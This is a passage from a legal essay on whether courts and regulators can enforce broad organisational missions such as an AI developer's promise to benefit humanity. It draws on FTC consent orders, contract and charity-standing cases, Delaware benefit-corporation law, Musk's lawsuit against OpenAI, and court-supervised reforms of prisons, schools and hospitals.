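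The FTC had a reason to keep some loose language. The order lasts 20 years, and a safeguard that makes sense in 2019 may be useless long before 2039. So the order combines fixed measures with a duty to reassess the risks every year and change the programme in response. The fixed measures are easy to enforce but will go out of date. The duty to reassess will stay relevant, though it is hard to enforce beyond checking that a written reassessment exists. An AI order would face the same trade-off, but its fixed measures would go out of date much sooner.

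### Have the newer orders held?

No appeals court appears to have ruled on the new wording. DealerBuilt and similar companies agree to their orders and, in doing so, waive most of their chances to contest them. A court may test the wording only when the FTC seeks a penalty and the company contests it.

The best evidence so far is from SpyFone, a company that sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones. In 2021 SpyFone and its owner, Scott Zuckerman, agreed to an FTC order that banned them from the surveillance business and required a security programme and outside assessments at any other business of Zuckerman's that collected personal information online. The FTC describes what followed in its ruling on Zuckerman's later request to cancel the order.

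In March 2023 FTC staff told Zuckerman that he was violating the order. His assessor had looked only at attestations but still found the security programme deficient in several ways. Zuckerman improved the programme and hired a new assessor, who by February 2024 considered it adequate, with two points still to fix. In June 2025 he asked the FTC to cancel the order or exempt his new businesses. He said that these businesses had no connection to data collection and that the security duties burdened them. The FTC refused, pointing out that the two claims could not both be true.

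The order changed what Zuckerman did without anyone going to court. It helped that staff could object to the kind of evidence the assessor had used, which is much easier to establish than whether security is good enough. But this was only one small businessman, and the FTC decided for itself whether he had complied with its order. Zuckerman responded with letters, but a large AI company could afford to litigate.

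The FTC still uses this approach. In June 2026 it finalised an order against Illuminate Education, a school-software company, after a breach that exposed data on 10 million students. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the company has 90 days to publish a schedule for how long it keeps data, and must obtain outside assessments every two years for 10 years, half as long as the DealerBuilt order required. In *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), the privacy campaign group EPIC credits the FTC with tightening the limits on holding data after the group objected that the draft was too weak.

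Another recent order, against the cryptocurrency company Illusory Systems, is closer to AI because almost the same wording could be used for an AI agent. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*, the company must have "a way to quickly pause or limit" any system that can take irrevocable actions, such as permanently transferring money, if the system "exhibits unexpected behavior". An inspector can check that the pause mechanism exists and works, but the wording also needs a time limit in minutes for "quickly" and a list of the events that count as "unexpected".

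### Loose promise, exact order

A promise can be less exact than the order that enforces it. The English High Court's decision in *Alfa Finance Holding AD v Quarzwerke GmbH* (2015) shows how a judge can supply the missing detail.

Alfa had sold most of its shares in a mining business to Quarzwerke, which promised to keep the business's old records for ten years and give Alfa "reasonable access" to them. Alfa asked for access, didn't get it, and sued for specific performance. Quarzwerke relied on Argyll to argue that the promise was too imprecise for a court to order.

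Judge Purle accepted that an order must not leave people in doubt about what to do. But Alfa's draft order was more exact than the contract. It listed documents in 12 categories, relating to four accounting periods, for inspection at an archive in Senovo, Bulgaria, over two weeks in February 2015. Purle said when a party can perform a promise in several ways, the court may specify one, just as it sets a new completion date when it orders someone to go through with a sale of land. He gave both sides permission to return to court if they ran into difficulties.

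He also read "reasonable" narrowly, as applying only to when and how Alfa saw the records. Alfa did not have to explain why it wanted them. He thought requiring an explanation would be "a recipe for potentially endless dispute".

A state attorney general or outside evaluator with a right to "reasonable access" to an AI company's safety records could follow Alfa's example and request a list of specific records, at a named place, within two weeks. The judge would have to write those details into the order itself. In Tjoflat's hypothetical, the FTC didn't mention x until the contempt hearing, which was too late.

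Purle could fill in the details because both sides knew what business records were and roughly what it meant to look at them. ClientEarth could not point to a similar shared understanding in *ClientEarth v Shell*, which the High Court decided in 2023. The environmental group owned 27 shares in the oil company and wanted permission to sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf over their handling of climate risk. It asked the court to order them to adopt and carry out a strategy to manage that risk in keeping with their legal duties. Mr Justice Trower refused permission, mainly because ClientEarth had not shown even an arguable case that the directors had broken those duties. He also considered the proposed order too imprecise to enforce; a judge would have had to choose Shell's climate strategy to make it exact.

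ClientEarth also wanted the directors to comply with a 2021 Dutch judgment that ordered Shell to cut its net carbon emissions by 45 percent by 2030. The figure was precise, but an appeal court in The Hague set the order aside in November 2024. The court agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but could not find a specific percentage that the law required. A court asked to enforce an AI mission would have the same trouble if the claimant proposed an exact limit, such as a cap on computing power, that had no basis in the company's own commitments or in a statute.

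### Loose wording when the remedy is money

Courts enforce much vaguer promises when they only have to award damages. Business contracts often require a party to use its "best efforts" or "commercially reasonable efforts", and judges interpret these phrases by finding a benchmark for the party's conduct.

In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), the Falstaff brewery had bought the Ballantine beer brand for cash and a royalty on each barrel it sold, and had promised "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". A new owner later took control, slashed Ballantine's advertising and let its sales collapse. Judge Friendly, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, said that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but could not pursue its own profit with no regard for Ballantine's sales.

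To set the damages, the court used the sales of two competing beers, Schaefer and Rheingold, to estimate how much Ballantine would have sold with proper effort. Ballantine's side only had to show that Falstaff didn't care about the volume of sales, without listing the steps Falstaff should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant to raise sales without financial disaster. In a contempt hearing, by contrast, the claimant has to prove disobedience by clear and convincing evidence.

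*Fortis v. Johnson & Johnson*, which Delaware's Court of Chancery decided in 2024, involved far more money. Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones. The contract required it to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach them, defined by the efforts it devoted to its own priority medical devices. Johnson & Johnson instead made Auris's main robot compete with an in-house project and then combined the two. The court awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion for this and for fraud. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling on the efforts clause but reversed a separate part of the decision that rested on an implied term.

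A court has no similar benchmark for "benefits all of humanity." It can't observe how humanity would have fared over the same years without OpenAI, and other AI developers are a poor comparison if they are all neglecting the same risks. A drafter can still use the technique from the Auris contract. For example, a company could promise its safety researchers at least as much computing power per person as it gives the team working on its main product. A judge could then check the company's records to see whether it kept the promise, and put the required amount in an order.

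## Who can take the mission to court?

A court will enforce even an exact promise only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, asks it to. A customer who doesn't get the propane she was promised can sue the supplier, but a person usually can't sue over a promise to benefit everybody just because she is one of the eight billion intended beneficiaries.

### A bishop with too much discretion

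English judges faced a version of this problem in Morice v Bishop of Durham. Ann Cracherode left the residue of her estate to the bishop, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. The bishop did not claim the money for himself. Her next of kin argued that the gift was void and that the money should go to them.

Sir William Grant agreed with the relatives in 1804. He thought "benevolence and liberality" covered more than the legal definition of charity. A present to a rich friend, for instance, would be liberal but not charitable. So the gift could be valid only as an ordinary trust, which needs a beneficiary who can enforce it. "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance," Grant said. Nobody could claim to be that person, because the bishop could pass over anyone.

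Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the decision in 1805. He reasoned that a court must be able to take over a trust if the trustee dies or misbehaves, but no judge could have told whether this bishop was misbehaving. An AI company's promise to benefit humanity leaves its directors about as free as the bishop was, and no member of the public can say she was owed a particular benefit.

### Why charities may have broad purposes

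A charitable trust doesn't need a named beneficiary, because the attorney general can ask the court to enforce it. The law can therefore allow very broad charitable purposes.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed the American rules in January 2026, when she sent Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to trial. Her ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), relies on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries. A purpose is charitable if achieving it would benefit the community enough, and there is no fixed test because communities' interests change. Someone can even leave money "for charitable purposes" and let the trustee choose which ones.

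So the OpenAI Foundation's purpose is unlikely to fail for being too broad. But the exception determines only who may sue, and a court could still find the wording too vague to enforce with an order.

The exception also makes enforcement depend on one official, who may not know what is happening inside a charity or have enough lawyers to act on it. In Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons (1964), the majority trustees planned to turn the college into a conventional medical school, and a minority sued to stop them. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The California Supreme Court let the minority trustees sue as well, partly because an attorney general might not hear of wrongdoing or might be too busy to act except in serious cases.

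An attorney general may also not want to sue. Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status, which lets a private person sue with the attorney general's authority. Bonta had not replied by March 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). By then Musk had named Bonta as a defendant, because Bonta had not responded to his efforts to bring him in as a plaintiff. Bonta may have had good reasons for not getting involved, since Musk owns a competing AI company and Bonta's office was conducting its own review of OpenAI's restructuring. But a member of the public who thought the review too lenient had no obvious way to make him do more.

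### Who else can sue a charity?

California law lets different people sue over different kinds of wrong. The table shows who they are, and how Musk fared as a former director and donor.

| Complaint | Who may sue | Could Musk? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (Corporations Code, section 5142) | The attorney general or a relator; the corporation, or a member on its behalf; a director or officer; anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets | Yes, because of his donations |
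| Self-dealing by directors (section 5233) | The attorney general; or, if the attorney general is joined in the case, the corporation, a member on its behalf, a director, an officer or a relator | No, because he was no longer a member or director |
| Removal of a director (section 5223) | The attorney general, a director or a minimum number of members | OpenAI argued that he could not |

Directors are well placed to notice a charity abandoning its mission because they see its papers and attend its meetings, but they may have voted for the change themselves. Members can help if they are independent of the board. OpenAI's members were not independent under its early bylaws.

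The law on donors is less settled. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, from 1959, said that a settlor, the person who creates a trust, could not sue to enforce it unless they had some other special interest. The 2012 volume of the third Restatement says a settlor can. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer rule. She also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA on detailed conditions. The donor said UCLA had not appointed a qualified surgeon, and the court let the donor sue even though the attorney general could have.

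In an October brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that no California court had adopted the newer rule on settlors. Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, but she is a federal trial judge interpreting state law, so California courts could still agree with OpenAI.

Even under the newer rule, a donor has to show that the gift created a trust. Money given for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates one, but money given for a charity's general purposes doesn't. A donor who writes "to support your mission" on a cheque to an AI nonprofit therefore probably has no right to sue. The donor would have a much better chance of being allowed to sue if the nonprofit had signed an agreement to publish its research and to return the money if it stopped publishing.

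People who are neither donors nor insiders can sue only if they have a special interest in the charity, beyond the interest everybody has in its work. The court in Holt wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. Someone who uses ChatGPT, or a campaign group that worries about AI, would therefore have difficulty suing over OpenAI's mission.

### Public benefit corporations

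In Delaware, only stockholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance competing interests. Four sections of the state's General Corporation Law set out what the company must do and who can sue.

Section 362 requires the certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The section also imposes the duty to balance that benefit against the other interests.

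Section 365 requires the directors to do the balancing, but gives them a good deal of protection. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who fall short will rarely owe damages personally unless they had a conflict of interest or the certificate makes them liable. A stockholder would therefore mostly sue for a declaration or an injunction, and an injunction to "balance properly" would be about as hard to write as one to pursue the mission.

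Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must state the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, the facts under those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded. The company doesn't have to make the report public, issue it every year, or use an outside standard unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

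Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares may sue to enforce the balancing duty. For companies listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent.

This makes a big difference for a large company. Michigan Public's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was worth $852 billion at the end of March 2026. Two percent of that is just over $17 billion, so a thousand employees who wanted to sue together would need to hold an average of $17 million in shares. If OpenAI Group listed its shares at the same value, that average would fall to $2,000. Anthropic's shares are already listed, so a single pension fund or a fairly rich individual can meet its threshold.

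As long as OpenAI Group is unlisted, few stockholders own enough stock to sue. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft do, but many of the directors the Foundation would be suing also sit on its board, and Microsoft invested to make money. An attorney general who wanted a balancing case brought would have to work through the Foundation, because section 367 has no exception for public officials.

Section 367 covers only suits about balancing, so on its wording a stockholder with a single share could sue over a missing section 366 report. A judge would also find it much easier to write an order to send the report than an order about balancing, because the judge can check whether the company has sent a report with the four required parts.

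Delaware has had public benefit corporations since 2013, but there is no well-known judgment in which a court found that a board had breached its duty to balance competing interests and ordered it to do better. Stockholders may have settled such disputes or raised them privately. The people allowed to sue have a financial reason not to, since a successful case would usually make the company spend more on the public and less on them. For now, anyone advising a board has the statute but no court decision showing how bad a decision must be to breach the duty.

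### Musk's theory

Musk's case is the closest any court has come to deciding whether an AI developer has abandoned its mission. He relied on what OpenAI's founders told him when he gave them money, and hardly at all on the mission clause.

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million. This included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. No gift agreement set conditions. Musk had only emails, such as a 2015 exchange in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

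In September 2017, as the founders argued about raising more money, Musk told the others to start their own company or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they committed. Altman wrote back that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another founder, sent a similar reassurance. But in November Brockman wrote privately that he didn't want to say they were committed: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose.

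Musk left the board in February 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and almost all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and in January 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion.

Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust with two fundamental terms, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would be open source. Both terms are far more specific than benefiting humanity, and a judge could check whether OpenAI had kept them by looking at its corporate structure or published code. But it was difficult for Musk to prove that he had donated the money on those terms.

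### The refused injunction

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, and he and his co-plaintiffs eventually brought 26 claims. In November he asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company during the case. To get this kind of preliminary injunction, a claimant must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that both fairness between the parties and the public interest favour an order.

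She refused on 4 March 2025 because she considered Musk's chance of proving a trust "a toss-up", which was not enough. The emails were suggestive, but other evidence implied that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

The judge was much more sympathetic to Musk on the other points. If there was a trust, she thought, an order protecting it would benefit the public, and the founders could hardly complain about having to keep the nonprofit structure they had promised. She also accepted that using public money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit company causes irreparable harm. So almost everything depended on whether a few emails between founders amounted to a trust. If they didn't, Musk would not have standing (Fortune, 2025).

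OpenAI (2025) welcomed this ruling as a rejection of Musk's attempt to slow the company down for his own benefit. Joseph Grundfest thought the judge saw a possible trust and a possibly serious flaw in OpenAI's plan but wanted more evidence, according to Stanford Law School's summary of NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Grundfest's reading fits the order better, because Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial on the trust claim.

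### The case goes to trial

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling that Musk's evidence was too weak to need a trial. It argued that his donations to its nonprofit were for general purposes and so created no trust. Musk had also donated through intermediaries, first a sponsor called YC.org and later donor-advised funds, which are accounts at institutions such as Fidelity and Vanguard. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money but can advise the fund where to send it. OpenAI argued that once Musk had given the money to these intermediaries, he had no right to sue over it.

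Gonzalez Rogers rejected these arguments on 15 January 2026. The funds had sent the money where Musk advised, and she did not want to make a large class of charitable gifts unenforceable just because donors had used an intermediary. She also thought a donor could create a trust by attaching a condition that merely repeated the charity's stated purpose. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust, even though the hospital already does research. Whether Musk had attached his two conditions was a question for trial.

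This ruling helps future donors, but the court decided only that Musk had enough evidence to be heard. It also left OpenAI's mission clause out of the dispute. If Musk had won, he would have shown that OpenAI broke conditions on one donor's gifts, which a court could have found without deciding what benefits humanity.

### What Musk asked for

Musk's first choice of remedy was money. In January 2026 he asked for disgorgement, an order to hand over wrongful gains. His expert multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of that share supposedly due to Musk's contributions. The claim could have reached $134 billion, according to Local News Matters' *Before the bell rings*.

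At that stage the money was to go to Musk himself, and much of it would have come from the OpenAI nonprofit. A lawsuit to protect a charity would have taken a fortune away from it and given it to one of the richest people in the world. On 7 April, less than three weeks before trial, he changed his mind. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, said he would seek nothing for himself and asked for five orders:

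- OpenAI's nonprofit and its businesses must permanently honour their founding commitments to safety-first development, open research and the broad benefit of humanity. The court would keep its power to punish contempt over any future product release, fundraising or deal that touched on them.
- Altman must leave the nonprofit's board, and he and Brockman must stop being officers of the for-profit company.
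- Altman and Brockman must hand their shares and other personal gains from the business to the nonprofit.
- Microsoft and others must also return what they had improperly gained at the nonprofit's expense.
- OpenAI must undo its conversion and operate as a charity again.

OpenAI (2026) objected three days later that a claim for money on the nonprofit's behalf belonged to the nonprofit. The judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring claims of that kind. Unlike an attorney general, Musk therefore had to choose between claiming money for himself, which would impoverish the charity, and claiming it for the charity, which he might lack standing to do.

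Musk also dropped his fraud claims shortly before trial, according to AI Law Wiki. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI and its founders. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that, at closing arguments, he was still seeking the two removals, the unwinding and money for the nonprofit.

### Too late

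The trial began on 27 April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a verdict on 18 May. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the form, which was about the deadline for bringing a claim (the statute of limitations). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its answer.

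Musk sued on 5 August 2024, and the deadline for a charitable-trust claim was three years. He would be too late if he had discovered the breach, or should have, before August 2021. He said he learned its true extent only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment led OpenAI to remove the limit on its investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had announced the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk had also publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft" in September 2020, which probably hurt his case.

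So nobody has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, or whether Musk's gifts created a trust. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless called the decision "substantive" because, he said, the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said there was no finding on breach of trust and that the evidence of a breach was strong. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" in a post quoted by The American Bazaar.

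The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury answered only the timing questions on the verdict form. Savitt is right that the jurors had to reject Musk's account of when he found out, but they did not have to decide why he waited. Despite Savitt's suggestion, they also did not find that OpenAI is still driven by its mission.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal, and no decision has been reported. He may have to wait, because Gonzalez Rogers postponed other claims to a second phase, and a party normally can't appeal until the trial court has decided every claim or the judge allows an earlier appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* expects the appeal court to consider only a narrow question, such as when a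 reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed. Musk's companies have another case against OpenAI, due for trial in Texas in March 2027, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) describes it as a competition case about AI chatbots.

Deadlines for suing will be a recurring problem in mission cases because a company usually abandons its purpose gradually. It sets up a subsidiary, moves some staff, takes an investment and later raises a limit on profits. Someone who sues at the first step may be told that nothing serious has happened yet, but waiting until the last step may be too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable-trust case, which offers some protection against gradual change. A drafter can also require the company to give a named person written notice of each important change, so that everyone knows when the time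 for suing began to run.

### Could the judge have supervised OpenAI?

If Musk had won, Gonzalez Rogers would have had to consider his five orders. The supervision objection applies to them very unevenly.

| Order | What a judge would have to check afterwards | Supervision objection |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the founding commitments permanently | Whether each release, fundraising or deal was safe, open and beneficial enough | Very strong |
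| Remove Altman and Brockman | Whether they have left | Weak |
| Altman and Brockman return their gains | Whether they have handed over a fixed amount | Weak, once the court has set the amount |
| Microsoft and others return their gains | The same, for many more transactions | Weak, but the accounting would be huge |
| Undo the conversion | Whether the assets and control are back with the charity | Moderate, because it has an end but could take years |

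An order to honour the founding commitments has nearly every fault that Lord Hoffmann found in the supermarket case. OpenAI called it "not remotely administrable" and said the court would be policing business decisions indefinitely. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but it was probably right on this point.

The order was also vague about what the commitments were. OpenAI's 2015 purpose clause did not mention safety and qualified its promise about open source. In April 2020 OpenAI replaced that promise with one to seek to distribute the technology. A judge would have had to piece together the duty to put safety first from emails and public statements, and then define it exactly.

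OpenAI also made a weaker argument, that court oversight would displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had approved its restructuring after more than a year of review and kept a role under the 2025 memorandum. But the court in Holt saw no reason why private claimants should not supplement the attorney general's power. If the attorneys general can supervise OpenAI, it is also hard to argue that supervision is impossible. They can, however, ask for documents, hold meetings and negotiate, while a judge in a contempt hearing has to decide whether someone broke an order.

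Musk pointed to the J. Paul Getty Trust, where an independent overseer monitored the charity after financial misconduct by its head. A similar monitor could have read OpenAI's test results and saved Gonzalez Rogers a great deal of work. An overseer of a charity's finances can check its spending against its accounts and the rules on self-dealing, but OpenAI's monitor would have needed someone to define what "safety-first" required before assessing the test results.

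## What happened when courts did supervise institutions

American judges have often supervised institutions in the way Musk wanted, though mostly public ones. Since the 1950s they have overseen school systems, mental hospitals, prisons and police forces, sometimes for decades. Lord Hoffmann worried that an order to carry on an activity would lead to an indefinite series of rulings. That happened in these cases, and their results help show whether the rulings were worth the trouble.

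### How a structural injunction works

A structural injunction reorganises an institution, because the legal violation comes from the way the whole place works and no single act would end it. The usual stages are:

1. The judge finds that the institution is breaking the law, usually the Constitution.
2. The officials in charge get a chance to propose a plan.
3. If the plan is inadequate, the judge hears experts and sets the terms, often as numbers. Alternatively, the two sides negotiate a settlement and the judge adopts it as an order, called a consent decree.
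4. The judge may appoint a special master, who holds hearings and works out details, or a monitor, who inspects and reports.
5. The officials and the monitor report to the judge at regular intervals.
6. The judge revises the terms when circumstances change, and moves on to fines or a receiver if the officials don't comply.
7. The order ends once the judge is satisfied that the institution obeys the law and will probably go on doing so.

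Most of the time goes into stages 3 to 6, which can repeat for years.

### From "deliberate speed" to square feet

The Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. A year later, in the second *Brown v. Board of Education* decision, it told trial judges to have the losing school boards admit Black children "with all deliberate speed". The Court set no deadline and did not define a desegregated school.

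Many Southern boards did almost nothing. According to Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991), about 1 percent of Black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy went to school with white children in the 1963–64 school year, and about 91 percent did by 1972–73. In between, the Supreme Court lost patience and demanded plans that would work immediately. But Congress had passed a law in 1964 that let the government withhold money from segregated schools, and Rosenberg gives Congress most of the credit. So the vague order was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

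Frank Johnson, a federal judge in Alabama, preferred numerical targets. In 1968 he told Montgomery's school board to work towards three white teachers for every two Black teachers in each school, the same ratio as in the district as a whole. For the coming year, he required larger schools to have at least one teacher in six from whichever race was in the minority on their staff. An appeals court thought this too rigid, but the Supreme Court restored Johnson's targets in 1969, partly because he had shown that he would adjust them if necessary.

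Johnson (1972), in *Wyatt v. Stickney*, applied the same method to Alabama's mental hospitals. Patients at Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa had sued in 1970. Johnson ruled that people the state confined for treatment had a constitutional right to treatment that gave them a realistic chance of improving. He gave officials the six months they had requested to provide it. When they failed, he held a hearing with leading psychiatric experts, and the two sides agreed on many of the conditions needed for such treatment.

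Johnson's order spelled out the broad right to treatment in specific numbers. For every 250 patients, a hospital needed 2 psychiatrists, 4 other doctors and 12 registered nurses. A shared bedroom could hold no more than six patients, with 80 square feet for each. Hospitals had to provide a toilet for every eight patients and a shower or bath for every 15. In an emergency, staff could restrain a patient for up to an hour without written approval from a qualified professional, and the approval lapsed after 24 hours.

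Bryce had about 5,000 patients, so it needed 40 psychiatrists. In 1971 Johnson had found that only three doctors on its treatment staff had some psychiatric training. He ordered a report on every standard within six months and warned that lack of money would be no excuse. He also set up a seven-member human rights committee at each hospital. He did not appoint a master, but told the officials he would if they fell short.

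A hospital can meet a staffing ratio by hiring staff or by discharging patients. Alabama did both, and Bryce's population fell sharply during the 1970s. That was good for people who should never have been there, but the ratio did not measure whether discharged patients received any care. Glass's *An Examination of "Right to Treatment" Standards* predicted wide side effects if other states adopted the standards, including changes in how governments divided their funds. The Alabama case ended in December 2003, after 33 years.

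Guards in Arkansas prisons punished men by putting them in windowless cells measuring eight feet by ten, with an average of four men to a cell and sometimes ten or eleven. The guards fed them a paste called "grue" that provided fewer than 1,000 calories a day. In 1969 and 1970, a judge told the state to fix its prisons but let officials decide how. By 1976, conditions in the isolation cells were still bad. The judge then limited the number of men in a cell, banned grue and set a 30-day limit on time in isolation.

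In *Hutto v. Finney* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a judge's 30-day limit on isolation in state prisons, although the state argued that 31 days was not necessarily unconstitutional. Officials had failed to comply with earlier orders, so the judge could use a simple rule to guard against further failure. The limit would also interfere little with running the prisons, because the state's corrections commissioner thought 14 days was normally enough. If an AI company repeatedly evaded a looser order, a judge could cite *Hutto* for a stricter one, especially if the company's own policy already contained a suitable numerical limit.

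*Brown v. Plata* (2011) concerned California's prisons, which held about 156,000 people in space designed for about 80,000. In two long-running cases, one over medical care and one over mental health care, courts had appointed a special master and a receiver and issued many orders, but prisoners were still dying for lack of treatment. In 2009 a three-judge panel decided that nothing would work until the prisons were less crowded, and ordered the state to reduce the prison population to 137.5 percent of design capacity within two years. Some of the evidence supported a limit of 130 percent and some supported 145, and the judges chose the midpoint. The Supreme Court upheld the order five to four.

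The order left California to decide how to meet the cap. From October 2011, the state sent people convicted of less serious felonies to county jails instead of prisons. It missed its deadlines and got an extension to February 2016, but it reached the target in early 2015, after voters reduced the penalties for some crimes in November 2014. The prisons covered by the cap then held about 113,000 people. Anyone could follow the state's progress from a weekly count.

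Meeting the cap ended the crowding that had made decent care impossible, but it did not fix the health care or supply the missing psychiatrists. In 2024 the judge in the mental health case held state officials in contempt for leaving too many treatment jobs unfilled, and in 2025 she began preparing to put a receiver in charge.

### Rikers Island

New York City's jails, most of them on Rikers Island, got worse under a consent decree with hundreds of fairly specific provisions. According to Swain (2025), *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager*, the city agreed to the 25-section decree in October 2015 to settle the sixth class action over its guards' use of force. A monitor and his team then filed more than 50 reports and made more than 700 recommendations.

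The court added three more orders in 2020 and 2021. By December 2021 the monitor thought the number of duties was a problem, because attempting them all without priorities would "simply immobilize the Department". After at least 15 meetings, the two sides agreed on a shorter plan in 2022 that concentrated on four basics, such as staffing and security. Neither that plan nor five further orders in 2023 worked.

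In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions. She found that violence and deaths in custody were worse than in 2015. The city did not dispute that the provisions were clear or that it had failed to comply with them. Their definite wording made the contempt ruling possible, but the Department of Correction was too badly run to carry them out.

The city offered to give its own commissioner extra powers. Swain decided instead to appoint an outside "remediation manager" who answers only to her. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Order Concerning Revision of Proposed Remediation Manager Appointment Order* (2025) set the final terms. The manager can use the commissioner's powers wherever the 18 provisions require it, including the powers to change policies, sign contracts and dismiss staff. If a law or contract prevents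 the manager from doing this, the manager can ask the court to override it.

Swain originally wanted a single plan for the whole job. The monitor considered a plan for years ahead "speculative at best", so the manager writes a new one each year, aiming to comply within seven years. The city regains control one provision at a time, normally 60 days after the monitor has reported substantial compliance for two consecutive six-month periods.

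Swain chose Nicholas Deml, who used to run Vermont's prisons. His first plan, the Remediation Management Team's *The Remediation Action Plan* (2026), runs to June 2027. It reports 130 fires and 2,978 fights in the jails between January and May 2026. The plan separates goals from steps, and states that the department will not reach many of the goals in the first year. One goal is for staff to lock doors reliably and stay at their posts. As a first step, the department had to send Deml a ranked list of its security failures by 1 October 2026. The department must then write a plan for each failure that names the official responsible and the data that will show whether staff have changed what they do.

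In September 2026 the monitor, Steve Martin, accused the department of evading oversight. According to *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026), the commissioner's chief of staff had told managers not to share any "idea, strategy, or work" with Martin or Deml before briefing the commissioner. Managers also had to send a deputy commissioner the minutes of every conversation with the two teams. The department put the second instruction on hold a day later, but Martin learned of both only from an anonymous tip.

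The law professor Margo Schlanger, who has served as a monitor, told Kost that a monitor who hears everything through the commissioner gets "a tilted, packaged, edited view". Swain could deal with this dispute quickly because she only had to compare the instructions with her earlier orders. Those orders gave Martin direct and confidential access to every employee and required the department to consult him at least three weeks before introducing a new policy.

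The wider results are still poor. The Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), filed on 30 September, found that the constitutional violations persisted and might in some cases have worsened. The department could not reliably tell where all its staff were. Martin urged it to narrow its efforts to four basic issues, much as he had in 2021. *Mamdani lays out plan to close Rikers by 2032* (Kost, 2026) reported that the city will be more than five years late in closing the jails, which the law requires by August 2027. On 3 December, *An ‘ongoing risk of harm’ on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor* (Lau, 2026) reported a further warning from Martin. Deml has had less than a year, so it is too early to say whether an outside manager can do better than a monitor.

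### Should judges do this at all?

Abram Chayes defended these cases in an influential 1976 article, "The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation". A traditional lawsuit concerns a past dispute between two parties and ends with a judgment. Chayes saw that judges in school and prison cases were instead shaping future conduct, hearing from many affected groups and staying involved after the ruling. He thought judges were fairly well suited to this work because they are independent of the institution's managers, can tailor a remedy to one place, and must respond to complaints that a bureaucracy could ignore.

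In "The Forms of Justice" (1979), Owen Fiss argued that courts exist mainly to give meaning to public values such as equality, and only secondarily to settle disputes. He thought large organisations had become the main threat to those values, so a judge who takes a constitutional right seriously must be willing to restructure such an organisation. His argument depends on there being a right to protect, so it would not obviously help someone who complains that a company has drifted from a purpose it chose for itself.

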